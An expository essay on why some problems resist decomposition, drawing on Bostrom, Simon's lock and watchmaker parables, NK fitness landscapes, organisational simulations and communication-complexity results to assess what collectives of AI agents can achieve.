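# Why some problems cannot be solved piece by piece, and what this means for collectives of AI systems

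## What it means to solve a problem in pieces

Decomposition means dividing a problem into subtasks whose results people or machines combine into a solution. Each subtask goes to one worker, who sees only what that subtask needs. Most large undertakings, from designing aircraft to running a restaurant chain, depend on decomposition. Some problems are easy to divide, but every attempt to divide others has failed. This difference determines how far many workers can replace one very able worker.

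The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a limit of this kind in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, by which he means a mind that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general domains. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with present-day communications and a million times the present population. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom concedes that this notion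 is murky, and he explains it through the gap between humans and other animals, which ants have not closed even though they live in large, well-ordered societies.

Speed helps most with a long series of steps that must be done in sequence. Collectives do best where workers can pursue the parts in parallel and verify them independently, as with the components of a space shuttle. Bostrom suggests that there may be problems that a quality superintelligence could solve, and perhaps a speed superintelligence too, but that a loosely integrated collective could not. Such problems would have "multiple complex interdependencies that do not permit of independently verifiable solution steps", and so "cannot be solved in a piecemeal fashion". They might also require concepts too deep for present-day humans to discover. His candidates are some kinds of art, strategy and scientific breakthrough, and, more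 speculatively, the old problems of philosophy. For example, he doubts that a large staff of hack writers could produce a novel equal to Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

This is a conjecture, and Bostrom hedges it in several ways. He admits that nobody can clearly see which problems belong to the class. He means a practical limit, since anyone with unlimited time and scrap paper could carry out any computation by hand. He exempts collectives that first make themselves more intelligent, and collectives that already have a speed or quality superintelligence among their members. He also allows that a collective whose members communicate increasingly well may eventually become a single mind. That makes the conjecture harder to refute, because if a closely knit group solved such a problem, a defender could reply that it had stopped being a loose collective.

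*Superintelligence 5*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, goes further and argues that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective can do at least as well. It reasons that a collective needs tasks that break into parallel subtasks, that communication between the parts adds more overhead, and that the group cannot finish any single piece of work as quickly as a comparable fast mind. An obvious objection is that groups bring together different knowledge and approaches. The post responds that one fast system could take different approaches at different times.

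That argument depends heavily on the word "comparable", because numbers may be far easier to increase than speed or quality. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute (hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency combined) grows about tenfold a year. If that held for a decade, developers could run about ten billion AI instances for each one they can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. The report treats large collectives of AI systems as one of four possible pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence.

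The members of such a collective would be agents, which are language models that work on a task over several steps, usually with tools such as a web browser. An agent's context is the text it can read when it produces its next output. This text has a maximum length, so an agent on a large project may see only a fraction of the material. In a handoff, one agent passes work to another through a message or summary. The receiving agent must rediscover anything the message omits or do without it.

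### Simon's lock

Bostrom's description combines interdependence among the parts with the lack of any way to verify a part alone. An older example helps to separate the two. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) imagined a safe whose lock has ten dials, each with one hundred settings. The lock has 100<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>20</sup>, combinations, and a person trying them blindly will need to try about half of them, 5 × 10<sup>19</sup>, on average before the door opens. At one combination a second, this takes about 1.6 trillion years.

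Now suppose the safe is defective, and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting. Each dial then takes about 50 trials on average, so all ten take about 500, and the same person finishes in a little over eight minutes. Simon credits the example to D. P. Simon, and notes that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this kind of search "selection by components".

With the click, a person can set each dial without regard to the other nine, never return to it, and check it on its own. The click is a local check, a test that shows whether one part is right before the whole is finished. The silent lock has only one test, pulling the handle, and the handle is as stuck with nine dials right as with none.

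The silent lock lacks feedback on individual dials. In one sense its dials are independent, because the right number for the fourth dial is the same whatever the others show. But a person who lands on that number gets no sign of it unless the other nine dials are also right, so the independence is of no use.

The opposite case is easy to construct. Take a lock that clicks, but whose right setting for each dial depends on the right setting of the dial before it, so that the second dial cannot click until the first is in place. Every step now has a local check, and one person working alone still needs only about 500 trials. Ten people do no better, because nine of them have to wait. With Simon's independent dials, ten people could take a dial each and finish in about 91 rounds on average. (The figure is 91 and not 50 because the door stays shut until the slowest of the ten has finished.)

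There are also cases between the clicking lock and the silent one. If a click comes only when two neighbouring dials are both right, each pair has 10,000 settings and takes about 5,000 trials, so the five pairs take 25,000. If a click comes only when five dials are right together, the two blocks need 10<sup>10</sup> trials between them, or more than three hundred years at one a second. In general, with *n* dials of *m* settings and a click for each block of *k* dials, the average is about

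$$\frac{n}{k}\cdot\frac{m^{k}}{2}$$

The work grows in proportion to the number of blocks, but exponentially with the size of each block. A lock's difficulty therefore depends mainly on how many dials must all be right before any sign of progress appears, and much less on the total number of dials. A clicking lock with a thousand dials would take 50,000 trials, a long day's work.

Simon used the lock to illustrate problem solving in general. Someone looking for the proof of a theorem tries one permitted transformation after another and checks each new expression for signs that it is closer to the goal. These signs serve the same purpose as the clicks in Simon's safe, but they are seldom as reliable, because an expression can look simpler without leading to a proof, while a dial that has clicked is correctly set and never needs to be changed.

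The lock has a more serious gap as a model of Bostrom's conjecture. The silent lock shows why a division into parts can fail, but it gives no reason to expect that a more intelligent solver would succeed. Simon assumes that all combinations are equally probable, and he warns that his example may therefore overstate how much partial results save in biological evolution. Under the same assumption, a quality superintelligence facing a silent lock has to try settings one by one like any other solver.

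That requires the solution to have a pattern that a solver can recognise. Suppose the owner of the silent safe had set the dials to 31, 41, 59, 26 and so on, the digits of pi taken two at a time. Someone who thinks of this opens the door at the first attempt, but someone responsible only for the fourth dial has no reason to prefer 26 to any other number. Simon names previous experience as a second source of guidance in problem solving, besides feedback from trials, and such experience may apply only to the whole combination. Bostrom's conjecture is most plausible for problems of this type, where nothing shows whether a single part is right, and only someone who sees the whole and has the necessary concepts can recognise the pattern.

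### Three ways to share the work

A crowd can open even the silent lock faster than one person can. If a million people each had an identical copy and a different range of 10<sup>14</sup> combinations to try, one of them would find the right combination after about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> rounds. That is still 1.6 million years, but it is a millionth of the time that one person would need. They wouldn't have to communicate until someone's lock opened. Computers search for an encryption key by brute force the same way, and *N* machines get through the possible keys *N* times as fast as one.

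Sharing out the candidates divides the work among more people without reducing the total. Each dial on the lock has 100 settings, so a million people (100<sup>3</sup>) can cover every combination of three dials, and each of them is left with the equivalent of a silent lock with seven. The ten-billionfold growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues get by extending current trends for a decade would cover five dials. If the silent lock had only three dials, a million people would need one attempt each. A crowd may still solve a problem that nobody can divide into parts if the candidates are few enough and a complete candidate is easy to test.

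The members of the crowd must also check different candidates. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one, unless they found a clever way to complement each other. Ten people with the same habits will mostly open the same pages first. It is easy to assign each person a range in advance on the lock, but much harder to divide up the places where an answer might be.

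When workers share out the parts of a solution, each produces a piece of the answer rather than a guess at all of it. Ten people at the ten clicking dials work this way, as do engineers who build separate components of a spacecraft. Local checks can reduce the total work enormously, even for one person working alone. With the dials, they reduce it from 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> trials to 500. Real components are rarely as separate as the dials. Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. A team that divides such a system can do most, but not all, of its work separately.

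A group can also divide a procedure into steps, with each worker passing the result to the next. On the lock whose dials depend on one another in order, ten people could work as a relay, one to a dial, but they would need the same 500 trials as a single person. The relay would save time only if they had many such safes to open, because then all ten could work at once, as on an assembly line. Even with one safe, though, each person needs to understand only one dial and the setting that came before. That could be reason enough to use a relay of agents when the whole task does not fit into one agent's context. However, the relay requires nine handoffs, and information could be lost at each one.

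A problem can therefore be impossible to decompose but possible to work on in parallel, or the reverse. Nobody can set the silent lock one dial at a time, but a million people can try different combinations at once. The lock with dependent dials divides into ten short steps with a check after each, but adding people does not speed it up.

Bostrom's conjecture is about solving problems in pieces, so by itself it does not rule out success by a crowd in which everyone attempts the whole problem. His MegaEarth gets much of its strength this way. He supposes that a scientist of the rank of Newton or Einstein is born at least once for every ten billion people, which would give the planet 700,000 of them alive at once. Some of them, each working alone, could solve a problem that nobody can divide. Success is harder for a collective in the narrower sense, where many agents work on a problem that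 none of them could solve alone. They can still pool guesses at the whole answer, as on the lock, but only if guesses take little effort and somebody can recognise a good one. Otherwise they have to divide the problem itself. It is an open question whether AI systems that are individually too weak can do this well enough to replace a stronger one.

Several things can make it hard for workers to solve a problem in pieces. Subtasks may be interdependent to varying degrees, meaning that the right answer to one depends on the answers to others. The workers may need to tell one another more than their messages can hold. Some steps cannot begin until earlier ones end, and the longest chain of such steps, called the problem's serial depth, sets a minimum time however many workers there are. Workers may be unable to tell whether a step is right until the whole problem is solved. Someone also has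 to find a good way to divide the problem, which took no effort with Simon's safe because its ten dials were visible on the door.

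## When the best choice for one part depends on the others

Two specialists are designing a product, each choosing version A or B of their own part. If both choose A, the product earns 5. If both choose B, it earns 10. If they choose different versions, the parts do not fit together and the product earns nothing. Suppose both have started with A. If either switches alone, earnings fall from 5 to 0, so neither switches, and the product keeps earning half of what it could. In Simon's silent lock, a trial gave no sign of progress until the door opened, whereas these specialists get a clear sign after every trial, but it leads them away from the better design.

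This trap arises only if one specialist's choice can reverse which option is better for the other to choose. If mixed choices earned 6, the first specialist to switch to B would gain 1 and the second would gain 4. The gain from switching would still depend on what the other specialist had chosen, but B would be better either way, so there would be no trap.

The two also have to take turns. If one has chosen A and the other B, either can help by switching to match the other. But if both switch at once, they still don't match, the product still earns nothing, and they could keep swapping indefinitely.

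Suppose twenty specialists work in ten such pairs, whose earnings add up. Each pair can settle at AA or BB, so there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations that no specialist can improve alone, and only one of them is the best. If the specialists start with random choices and switch one at a time in random order, each pair has an even chance of reaching BB. All ten pairs reach it in about one attempt in a thousand, though the average result is 75 out of a possible 100. A manager who assigns one person to each pair instead of each part gets the full 100, because one person can easily compare a pair's four combinations.

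### Strong links inside, weak links between

The ten pairs are an extreme case because the pairs don't interact with each other at all. In a 1961 paper with the economist Albert Ando, Simon had developed the theory of nearly decomposable systems, where such interactions are weak. Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms let a little through, and the thin partitions between the cubicles in each room let a lot through. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles in each room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ widely. After several days, the temperature has evened out across the whole building.

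Simon concludes from this that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. Over the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building's temperature changes.

A team with a problem like this would be fortunate, because each group could work on its own room for a while, send the others a single number, and adjust. A single number is enough because temperature differences inside a room disappear before they can much affect the next room. Design decisions may not average out in this way. The position of a connector may hardly matter to the group that chooses it, yet determine whether a neighbouring component fits.

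Simon accepts that very few of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thinks they are common in nature and society, and gives the departments of a firm as an example. He notes that the consumption sector of the economy is an exception. Most industries deal heavily with only a few others, but the consumption sector has strong links to nearly all of them because consumers buy their products.

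### The two watchmakers

To explain why such systems are common, Simon tells a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who both make watches of about 1,000 parts. Phone calls keep interrupting them, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

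Suppose the chance of an interruption is *p* each time a watchmaker adds a part. The average number of additions he needs to finish an assembly of *n* parts, counting all the failed attempts, is

$$\frac{(1-p)^{-n}-1}{p}$$

With *p* = 0.01, Tempus finishes about one attempt in 23,000, and an average attempt lasts about 100 additions, so he needs 2.3 million additions to finish a watch. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself). Each takes 10.6 additions on average, about 1,170 in all. At one addition a second, Hora finishes a watch in twenty minutes, while Tempus needs 27 days of nonstop work.

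The ratio is about 2,000. Simon gives about 4,000 because he assumes that Hora adds five parts in each attempt. That is roughly right for attempts interrupted by the telephone, but nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and in those he adds all ten parts.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on the rate of interruptions. At one in a thousand, Tempus takes only about 50% longer than Hora. Below about one in five thousand, Tempus is faster, because without interruptions Hora's method takes 1,110 additions and Tempus's takes 1,000.

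Simon concludes that hierarchies are common because they are the complex forms that have had time to evolve. The argument is plausible for things that already exist, but it gives us less reason to expect that unsolved problems will divide well. If problems that divide well are quicker to solve, people will tend to have solved them first, and a larger share of the remaining problems will not divide well.

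The parable also assumes that Hora's subassemblies stay correct once he has finished them, which was not true of the two specialists' work. Nothing he learns while building the ninetieth forces him to go back and change the third.

### Landscapes with many peaks

Biologists face the same difficulty with genes, because the effect of a mutation can depend on which other genes are present. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, treated evolution as a walk through a space of variants, in which each step leads to a fitter variant one mutation away. One can picture such a space as a landscape in which each combination of choices is a place, its height is the value of the whole, and its neighbours are the combinations that differ from it in one part. A local peak is a place from which changing any one part leads downhill. AA and BB are both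 local peaks, but AA is lower.

Together with Weinberger, they went on to propose the NK model, in which a researcher can adjust how rugged the landscape is. It has *N* parts with two settings each. The contribution of each part depends on its own setting and on the settings of *K* other parts:

$$F(\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}X_i\left(\sigma_i,\sigma_{j_1},\dots,\sigma_{j_K}\right)$$

Here σ is a full list of settings, and *j*<sub>1</sub> to *j*<sub>K</sub> are the parts that influence part *i*. Each *X<sub>i</sub>* is a table of 2<sup>K+1</sup> random numbers, one for each combination of settings of part *i* and those K parts.

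With *K* = 0, each part has a better setting whatever the others do. The landscape has a single peak, and *N* people working separately will reach it. With *K* = *N* − 1, any change alters every contribution, so the value of each combination is an independent random number. A combination is then a local peak if it beats its *N* neighbours, which means being the highest of *N* + 1 independent draws. The chance of that is 1/(*N* + 1), and with 2<sup>N</sup> combinations the expected number of peaks is

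$$\frac{2^{N}}{N+1}$$

For ten parts this gives about 93 peaks, for twenty about 50,000, and for thirty about 35 million. Uphill walks are also short. About half of all combinations are better than a random starting point, and each random improvement roughly halves that share. After about log<sub>2</sub> *N* steps, probably none of the *N* neighbours is better, so the walk stops. With a thousand parts, this takes around ten changes.

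Many practical cases lie between the two extremes, with a small *K*, and their highest peaks have many settings in common, according to *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007). A team stuck on a fairly good peak would then already have many of the settings of a better one.

This stops being true when *K* grows in proportion to *N*. Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, proved that such landscapes contain exponentially many combinations close to the best, any two of which differ in about half of their parts. Their results are more exact when *K*/*N* is above about 0.17. If each part depends on half of the others, for example, any two different combinations in a large system that score above 88 per cent of the maximum (measured from the average) have no contribution in common, because every part depends on a set of settings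 in one that did not occur in the other. A team with one excellent design has therefore learned nothing about what the parts will contribute in another excellent design.

The team also cannot move gradually from one near-best combination to another without accepting worse ones along the way. Chen and Tang show that a route that stays near-best must at some point change about half of the parts in a single step. They also show that gradual routes do exist at any given level short of the maximum if *K*/*N* is small enough, so a team that needs only a good design is in a much better position than one that needs the best.

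### Simulations of divided search

In the NK model, the researcher decides which parts interact, but designers of real products have to guess. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) gives the example of Intel's Itanium processor, drawn from a press account. A project team of up to 500 people had split the chip's functions among separate groups. When they first put the modules together in 1996, the chip was far too large to manufacture economically. Later, when engineers sped up slow signals in one module, they upset the timing in others, and the groups responsible for those modules had to redo their designs.

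Ethiraj and Levinthal built a simulation to measure how much wrong boundaries between teams reduce performance. A firm makes 30 yes-or-no decisions, which form five modules of six, with strong interactions inside each module and weak ones between them. Without knowing this structure, the firm divides the decisions equally among 1, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 or 30 teams. In each period, all teams simultaneously pick one of their own decisions at random, and each team reverses its decision if that would raise its own performance with everything else unchanged. Performance starts at about 0.5.

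With five teams, the correct number, the firm levelled off at 0.680. A single team in charge of everything reached 0.663 after 100 periods and 0.685 after 1,000, so it improved slowly but ended at least as high. With thirty teams making one decision each, performance stopped improving after about ten periods and then fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575. Firms with ten or fifteen teams also did significantly worse than firms with five. Firms with three or six teams did about as well as those with five.

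The result for six teams shows how much error a firm can tolerate. Each team took a consecutive block of five decisions, so every boundary between teams cut through a real module. This split 35 of the 75 pairs of decisions that belonged together, but the damage was too small to detect. With ten teams, 45 pairs were split and the damage was clear. This is only indirect evidence about dividing a problem in the wrong places, because Ethiraj and Levinthal varied the number of teams and did not test five teams with the decisions grouped wrongly.

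Splitting decisions among too few teams slows the firm down, because each team tries only one change per period, but splitting them among too many does lasting harm. A team that sees only its own decisions accepts changes that help it and hurt the others, the others respond, and the firm keeps undoing its own progress. The main cause must be that each team judges a change by its own results, rather than that the teams all move at once, as the two specialists who kept swapping did. When Ethiraj and Levinthal let only one team act in each period, they got similar results, only more slowly.

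They found an exception when firms only copied better modules from one another. Splitting too finely then did less harm than splitting too coarsely, because swapping a large module replaces good decisions along with bad ones. When firms also experimented with their own changes, splitting too finely again did more harm. Ethiraj and Levinthal therefore advise designers who are unsure of the true structure to err towards fewer, larger modules.

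The economists Luigi Marengo and Giovanni Dosi model a different kind of team in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving* (2005). Everyone on the team judges a change by its effect on the whole. Marengo and Dosi rank every combination of settings from best to worst and divide the parts into blocks. Workers may change any number of parts inside one block as long as the whole does not get worse. Such a team can still get stuck before it reaches the best combination.

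Their smallest example has three parts, each set to 0 or 1. The best combination is 100, the second best is 010 and the third is 110. If three workers control one part each, they get stuck when they reach 010, because changing any single digit makes things worse. If one worker controls the first two digits and another controls the third, they can go from 010 to 100 in one move, and they reach the best combination from every starting point. No such division works if the second-best combination differs from the best in every part, as AA would in a version of the opening example with more specialists, because only a worker who controls all the parts can move from it to the best.

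Marengo and Dosi then asked how often this happens in NK landscapes with twelve parts. Even for very small *K*, guaranteeing the best solution nearly always required a block of all or almost all twelve parts. They conclude that a little interdependence, if spread widely enough, makes a problem practically indivisible. But their standard is strict: a team must reach the single best combination from any starting point. When they accepted any of the top few per cent of solutions, smaller blocks were enough, and each part they removed from the largest block halved the expected search time.

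They also compared twelve separate workers with an undivided search on an indivisible problem with twelve parts. The workers improved quickly and were well ahead for the first 180 trials, but then they got stuck. The undivided search found the best combination after more than 3,000 trials, by trying combinations at random until it had covered much of the space. That was feasible because twelve parts have only 4,096 combinations. Forty parts would have about a trillion, and the same search would take too long to be practical.

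The early lead matters because managers and markets often judge by early results. Marengo and Dosi argue that strong competition tends to favour organisations that divide their work too finely, since those organisations improve fastest at first. But in simulations where the ranking of solutions changed often, organisations that did not divide the problem at all took over, even when the problem was fully divisible. Each change could leave an organisation with a very bad solution, and from there a large random jump is more likely to help than a small adjustment, and helps more.

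### Which parts are linked to which

*K* measures how many links each part has, but not where they go. In one of the two usual versions of the NK model, each part depends on its nearest neighbours in a fixed order. In the other, it depends on parts chosen at random. *Local Optima Networks* (2014) reports that earlier work found no significant difference between the two in the average number of peaks. The versions are therefore about equally hard for someone improving one part at a time, but they differ greatly for someone who wants the best combination and is willing to keep records.

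When 20 parts with 10 possible values each form a chain, and each part interacts only with its neighbors, workers can always find the best combination by handling one part at a time. The first worker finds the best value of part 1 for each value of part 2 and records the results in a table of ten lines. This takes 10 × 10 = 100 comparisons, and nobody else needs to think about part 1. The next worker uses the table to find the best value of part 2 for each value of part 3, which takes another 100 comparisons. At the end of the chain, the last worker picks the best value of part 20, and the others look up their own values in turn, working back to part 1. The whole procedure takes about 2,000 comparisons.

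The same trick works for the two specialists, who were stuck because each knew only the other's current choice. The first reports its best answer to each choice the second could make: A is the best answer to A and earns 5, while B is the best answer to B and earns 10. This two-line list is enough for the second to choose B.

With more links, the tables grow. Before a worker can set a part aside, the table has to cover every combination of the unfinished parts that interact with it. Those parts then have to be considered together, because they share a table. The largest number of unfinished parts that any one table must cover, when the workers deal with the parts in the best possible order, is the treewidth of the problem. With *n* parts, *d* values for each and treewidth *w*, the cost of an exact solution is at most about

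$$n\cdot d^{\,w+1}$$

The next table applies this to 20 parts with 10 values each.

| Pattern of links | Number of links | Treewidth | Table entries, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 19 | 1 | 2,000 |
| One central part linked to all others | 19 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Ladder (two chains of ten, with rungs) | 28 | 2 | 20,000 |
| Eight parts all linked together, twelve separate | 28 | 7 | 10<sup>8</sup> |
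| Every part linked to every other | 190 | 19 | 10<sup>20</sup> |

The ladder and the cluster of eight have the same number of links, but the cluster takes about 5,000 times as much work to solve. The central part in the second row has 19 links but doesn't make the problem hard, because once its value is fixed, the other nineteen parts no longer depend on one another. Nineteen people could then work on them at the same time, repeating the work for each of the central part's ten values. When every part is linked to every other, the tables save no work, and the solver faces 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, as many as on Simon's lock.

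In the NK model with neighbouring links and a fixed *K*, the treewidth stays the same however many parts there are. With 100 parts and *K* = 2 it is 4, and about 3,200 table entries are enough to find the best combination. But the number of local peaks in such landscapes grows exponentially with *N*, as Chen and Tang report from earlier proofs. A problem can therefore have many points where people who improve their own parts separately get stuck, and still be easy to divide among people who pass on tables. When the links are random, the treewidth tends to grow with the number of parts, and the method soon becomes impractical. *An Analysis of Phase Transition in NK Landscapes* (2011) notes that the model is NP-complete for *K* ≥ 2, so no known method solves every case without the time growing explosively as parts are added.

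A problem with high treewidth can still be easy to solve. In a system of twenty linear equations where every unknown appears in every equation, every pair of unknowns is linked, yet eliminating the unknowns one at a time solves the system in about 3,000 multiplications. The formula gives the amount of computation needed by a general method that treats each table as an arbitrary list of numbers, but linear equations have a regularity that makes those lists unnecessary.

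### What the models leave out

This is also the largest gap in the NK model. Its contributions are random numbers, so nobody can do better by understanding them. An experienced engineer may know in advance that a bigger engine needs a stronger wing, and will change both together without first trying each alone. A more capable solver might see many such connections at once, but the NK model cannot measure that advantage because it contains no regularities to discover. The simulated firms do have a modular structure, but their teams never learn it.

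The list of parts is also fixed from the start. Marengo and Dosi point out that a real worker can divide an assigned subtask again, which their model does not allow. Describing the problem in different terms may even remove some of the links between parts.

In both simulations, judging a change takes no effort and is always accurate. The firms in Ethiraj and Levinthal's model know exactly how a change would affect a team's performance before they make it, and Marengo and Dosi assume that the better of two combinations always wins. By contrast, the Itanium engineers could not tell that the chip was too large until they had put the modules together.

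Finally, the simulated workers never talk, so no team warns another of a coming change or proposes a joint one. The two specialists could escape from AA with one telephone call, but for the cluster of eight parts, the first worker would have to pass on a table with ten million lines.

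## How much the parts must tell one another

The first worker in that cluster could send the others a table of ten million lines to tell them what they need, but a better-chosen message might be much shorter. In 1979 the computer scientist Andrew Yao began the study of how short such messages can be, a field theorists now call communication complexity.

In the simplest case, two parties each hold part of the input, such as a string of *n* bits each, and want to compute something that depends on both parts. They agree on a procedure in advance, then take turns sending bits. The communication complexity of the problem is the number of bits that the best procedure needs in the worst case. It does not count computation, however long that takes. One party can always send its whole string, so the communication complexity is never much more than *n*. Some problems need far fewer bits, while others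 need nearly *n*.

### Matching files and matching calendars

Suppose two offices each hold a file of *n* bits and want to know whether the files are identical. A procedure that never errs requires them to exchange at least *n* bits. With fewer, there would be fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> possible conversations for 2<sup>n</sup> possible files, so for some two different files, X and Y, the conversation would be the same when both offices hold X as when both hold Y. If one office held X and the other held Y, that same conversation would take place again, because what each office sends depends only on its own file and the messages so far. The offices would then wrongly conclude that their files match.

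The offices can send far fewer bits if they accept a small risk of error. The first office picks a random prime number below 2<sup>32</sup>, treats its file as one huge number, divides it by the prime, and sends the prime and the remainder, which together take 64 bits. The second office divides its own file by the same prime and compares remainders. Identical files always leave the same remainder, and different files do so only if the prime divides the difference between them. For files of a million bits, that difference has fewer than a million prime factors, and there are about 203 million primes to pick from, so the offices mistake different files for identical ones less than once in 200 times. Repeating the test with a second random prime brings this below one in 40,000. Longer files need only slightly longer primes, because the number of bits sent grows with the logarithm of *n*.

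Now suppose two people with calendars of *n* slots each want to know whether any slot is free for both, a problem called set disjointness. The input is as large as before and the answer is again yes or no, but randomness no longer helps much. The number of bits they must exchange provably grows in proportion to *n*, even if they accept a small risk of error.

Changing a single bit in a file almost always changes the remainder, so one short number depends on the whole file. A shared free slot affects only one position in the calendars, and neither person can tell from their own calendar which of their free slots matters. The proof is about the worst case, in which both people have many free slots but share at most one. If one slot in ten is free for both, checking fifty slots at random will find a shared one more than 99% of the time.

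How much the parts must communicate also depends on the precision required. Suppose two people each hold a million-bit string and want to know in how many places the strings differ. They can estimate the number to within about one per cent by comparing ten thousand random positions. To know it to within a thousand places, they need to exchange a number of bits comparable to the length of the strings.

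A short message can summarise some links between subtasks but not others, and we can't tell which from the amount of data. Two engineering teams can check with a short message that they are using the same version of a drawing. But they may have to go through nearly all of their thousands of assumptions to find out whether any of one team's conflict with any of the other's.

How much agents must communicate also depends on who speaks first. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that holds a table of *K* yes-or-no entries and another that knows which entry it needs. If only the agent with the table may speak, it must send a number of bits proportional to *K*, because it does not know which entry the other needs. If the other agent can ask first, the question takes log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits and the reply takes one, for a total of eleven bits when the table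 has 1,024 entries.

### What a summary leaves out

Workers usually send each other summaries. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, sets a limit on these. If *Y* is the answer, *X* is the source material and *M* is a summary made from *X* alone, then

$$I(Y;M)\le I(Y;X)$$

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. In words, a summary cannot carry more information about the answer than its source. It can carry just as much, if its writer keeps everything that bears on the answer. It may also be much easier to use, which the inequality does not measure.

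An accurate summary can still be useless. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. Both types are equally likely, and the order and delivery are independent. If a manager asks each agent for the probability that the order and delivery match, both will correctly answer 50 per cent whatever they have seen, and the manager learns nothing. If each agent names the connector type instead, the manager can work out whether they match. Probabilities work well in other cases, such as when three agents each read a different noisy sensor on the same machine and the sensors' errors are independent. Whoever combines their estimates only has to avoid triple-counting evidence that all three have seen, such as an inspection report.

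Chu and Shen tested this with two small Qwen models and a small Gemma model. The combined answer was right in 44 of 60 cases when agents checked orders against products and reported only probabilities, and in all 60 when a fixed rule forwarded the specifications themselves. Both Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so the form of the message caused their errors.

They also tried the table lookup with messages limited to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). Both Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when the agent that needed the entry asked first, but only 74 when the agent with the table had to send what it could without knowing the question. A more compact encoding removed this difference for tables of up to 64 entries, because the whole table then fitted into the message. The Gemma model gained nothing from asking first, because it left out the question in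 32 of 50 exchanges.

Even a complete message did not always lead to a correct answer. When the larger Qwen model received a full table of 1,024 entries in compact form, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and it answered all 25 only after the researchers let it reason for longer. The tasks are artificial and the models are small, but unlike most tests of agent teams, these show whether an error arose because the message lacked a fact or because the model receiving it failed to use that fact.

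### A centre that sees everything

A theorem by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, extends this reasoning from a single summary to a whole team. They model the team as a network without loops. Some agents receive signals from outside, such as a user's request or the result of a database search. They pass messages forward, and the last agent acts. Let *A* be that action, *Y* the correct one, ℓ the loss from a mistake and *E* all the outside signals together. Then

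$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(A,Y)]\ \ge\ V(E;\ell)$$

where *V* is the lowest average loss that anyone could achieve with *E*. No division of roles and no amount of internal discussion can do better than an ideal decision maker who sees every signal.

A team can do no better than a central decision maker with all the outside signals, who could work out what the team would do and either do the same or find something better. This holds because the team's action depends on the truth only through those signals and perhaps some random choices that carry no information about the truth.

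The theorem of Ao and colleagues assumes a centre with unlimited capacity, which takes in every signal, forgets nothing and always finds the best decision that the evidence allows. No real language model does this, so a team might well beat a single agent that cannot fit the material into its context or that overlooks a line on page 400. The theorem limits how well both teams and single agents can do, and only experiments can show which of them comes closer to that limit.

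The theorem is more useful as a guide to what extra agents can contribute. A reviewer can raise the limit on how well the team can do by running a test or consulting a new source. Rereading the team's conclusions can't raise that limit, though it may catch a mistake in the reasoning. In one experiment by Ao and colleagues, a planner used brief reports to assign resources to eight sets of service appointments, and got five right. A reviewer with the same reports also ended with five right, while a reviewer who could look up the full records got all eight. Eight cases is a small sample, but Ao and colleagues calculated that the planner and the first reviewer had already made the best decisions their reports allowed, so more thought would not have helped.

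They also show that each handoff in a chain of agents can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. How much is lost in practice depends on the agents and the form of their messages.

### Planning for what the other may have seen

Some teams have to act before their members can tell one another what they see. Suppose two guards are in separate rooms, each with two buttons and a light that turns red or green at random. They win if they press different buttons when both lights are red, or the same button otherwise. They may agree on any plan beforehand, but they cannot communicate once the lights are on.

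A plan specifies which button each guard presses on red and on green, so there are sixteen plans, and with any of them the guards win at most three times in four on average. If both guards always press the first button, they lose only when both lights are red. If one of them switches to the second button on red, they win when both lights are red but lose when only that guard's light is red. If one guard could send the other a single bit, they would win every time.

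Someone who saw both lights could decide what to do about each combination of colours separately. But the first guard does not know which colour the second is seeing, so what the first should press for red depends on what the second would press for either colour. All the entries of the two plans are therefore interdependent, like the parts of the designs in the previous section.

The number of possible plans grows extremely fast with the number of steps, because each agent needs an instruction for every sequence of observations it might make. With two possible observations, two possible actions and five steps, an agent's plan has 31 entries. That gives about two billion possible plans for each agent and 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> pairs of plans. With ten steps, the number of pairs has more than 600 digits.

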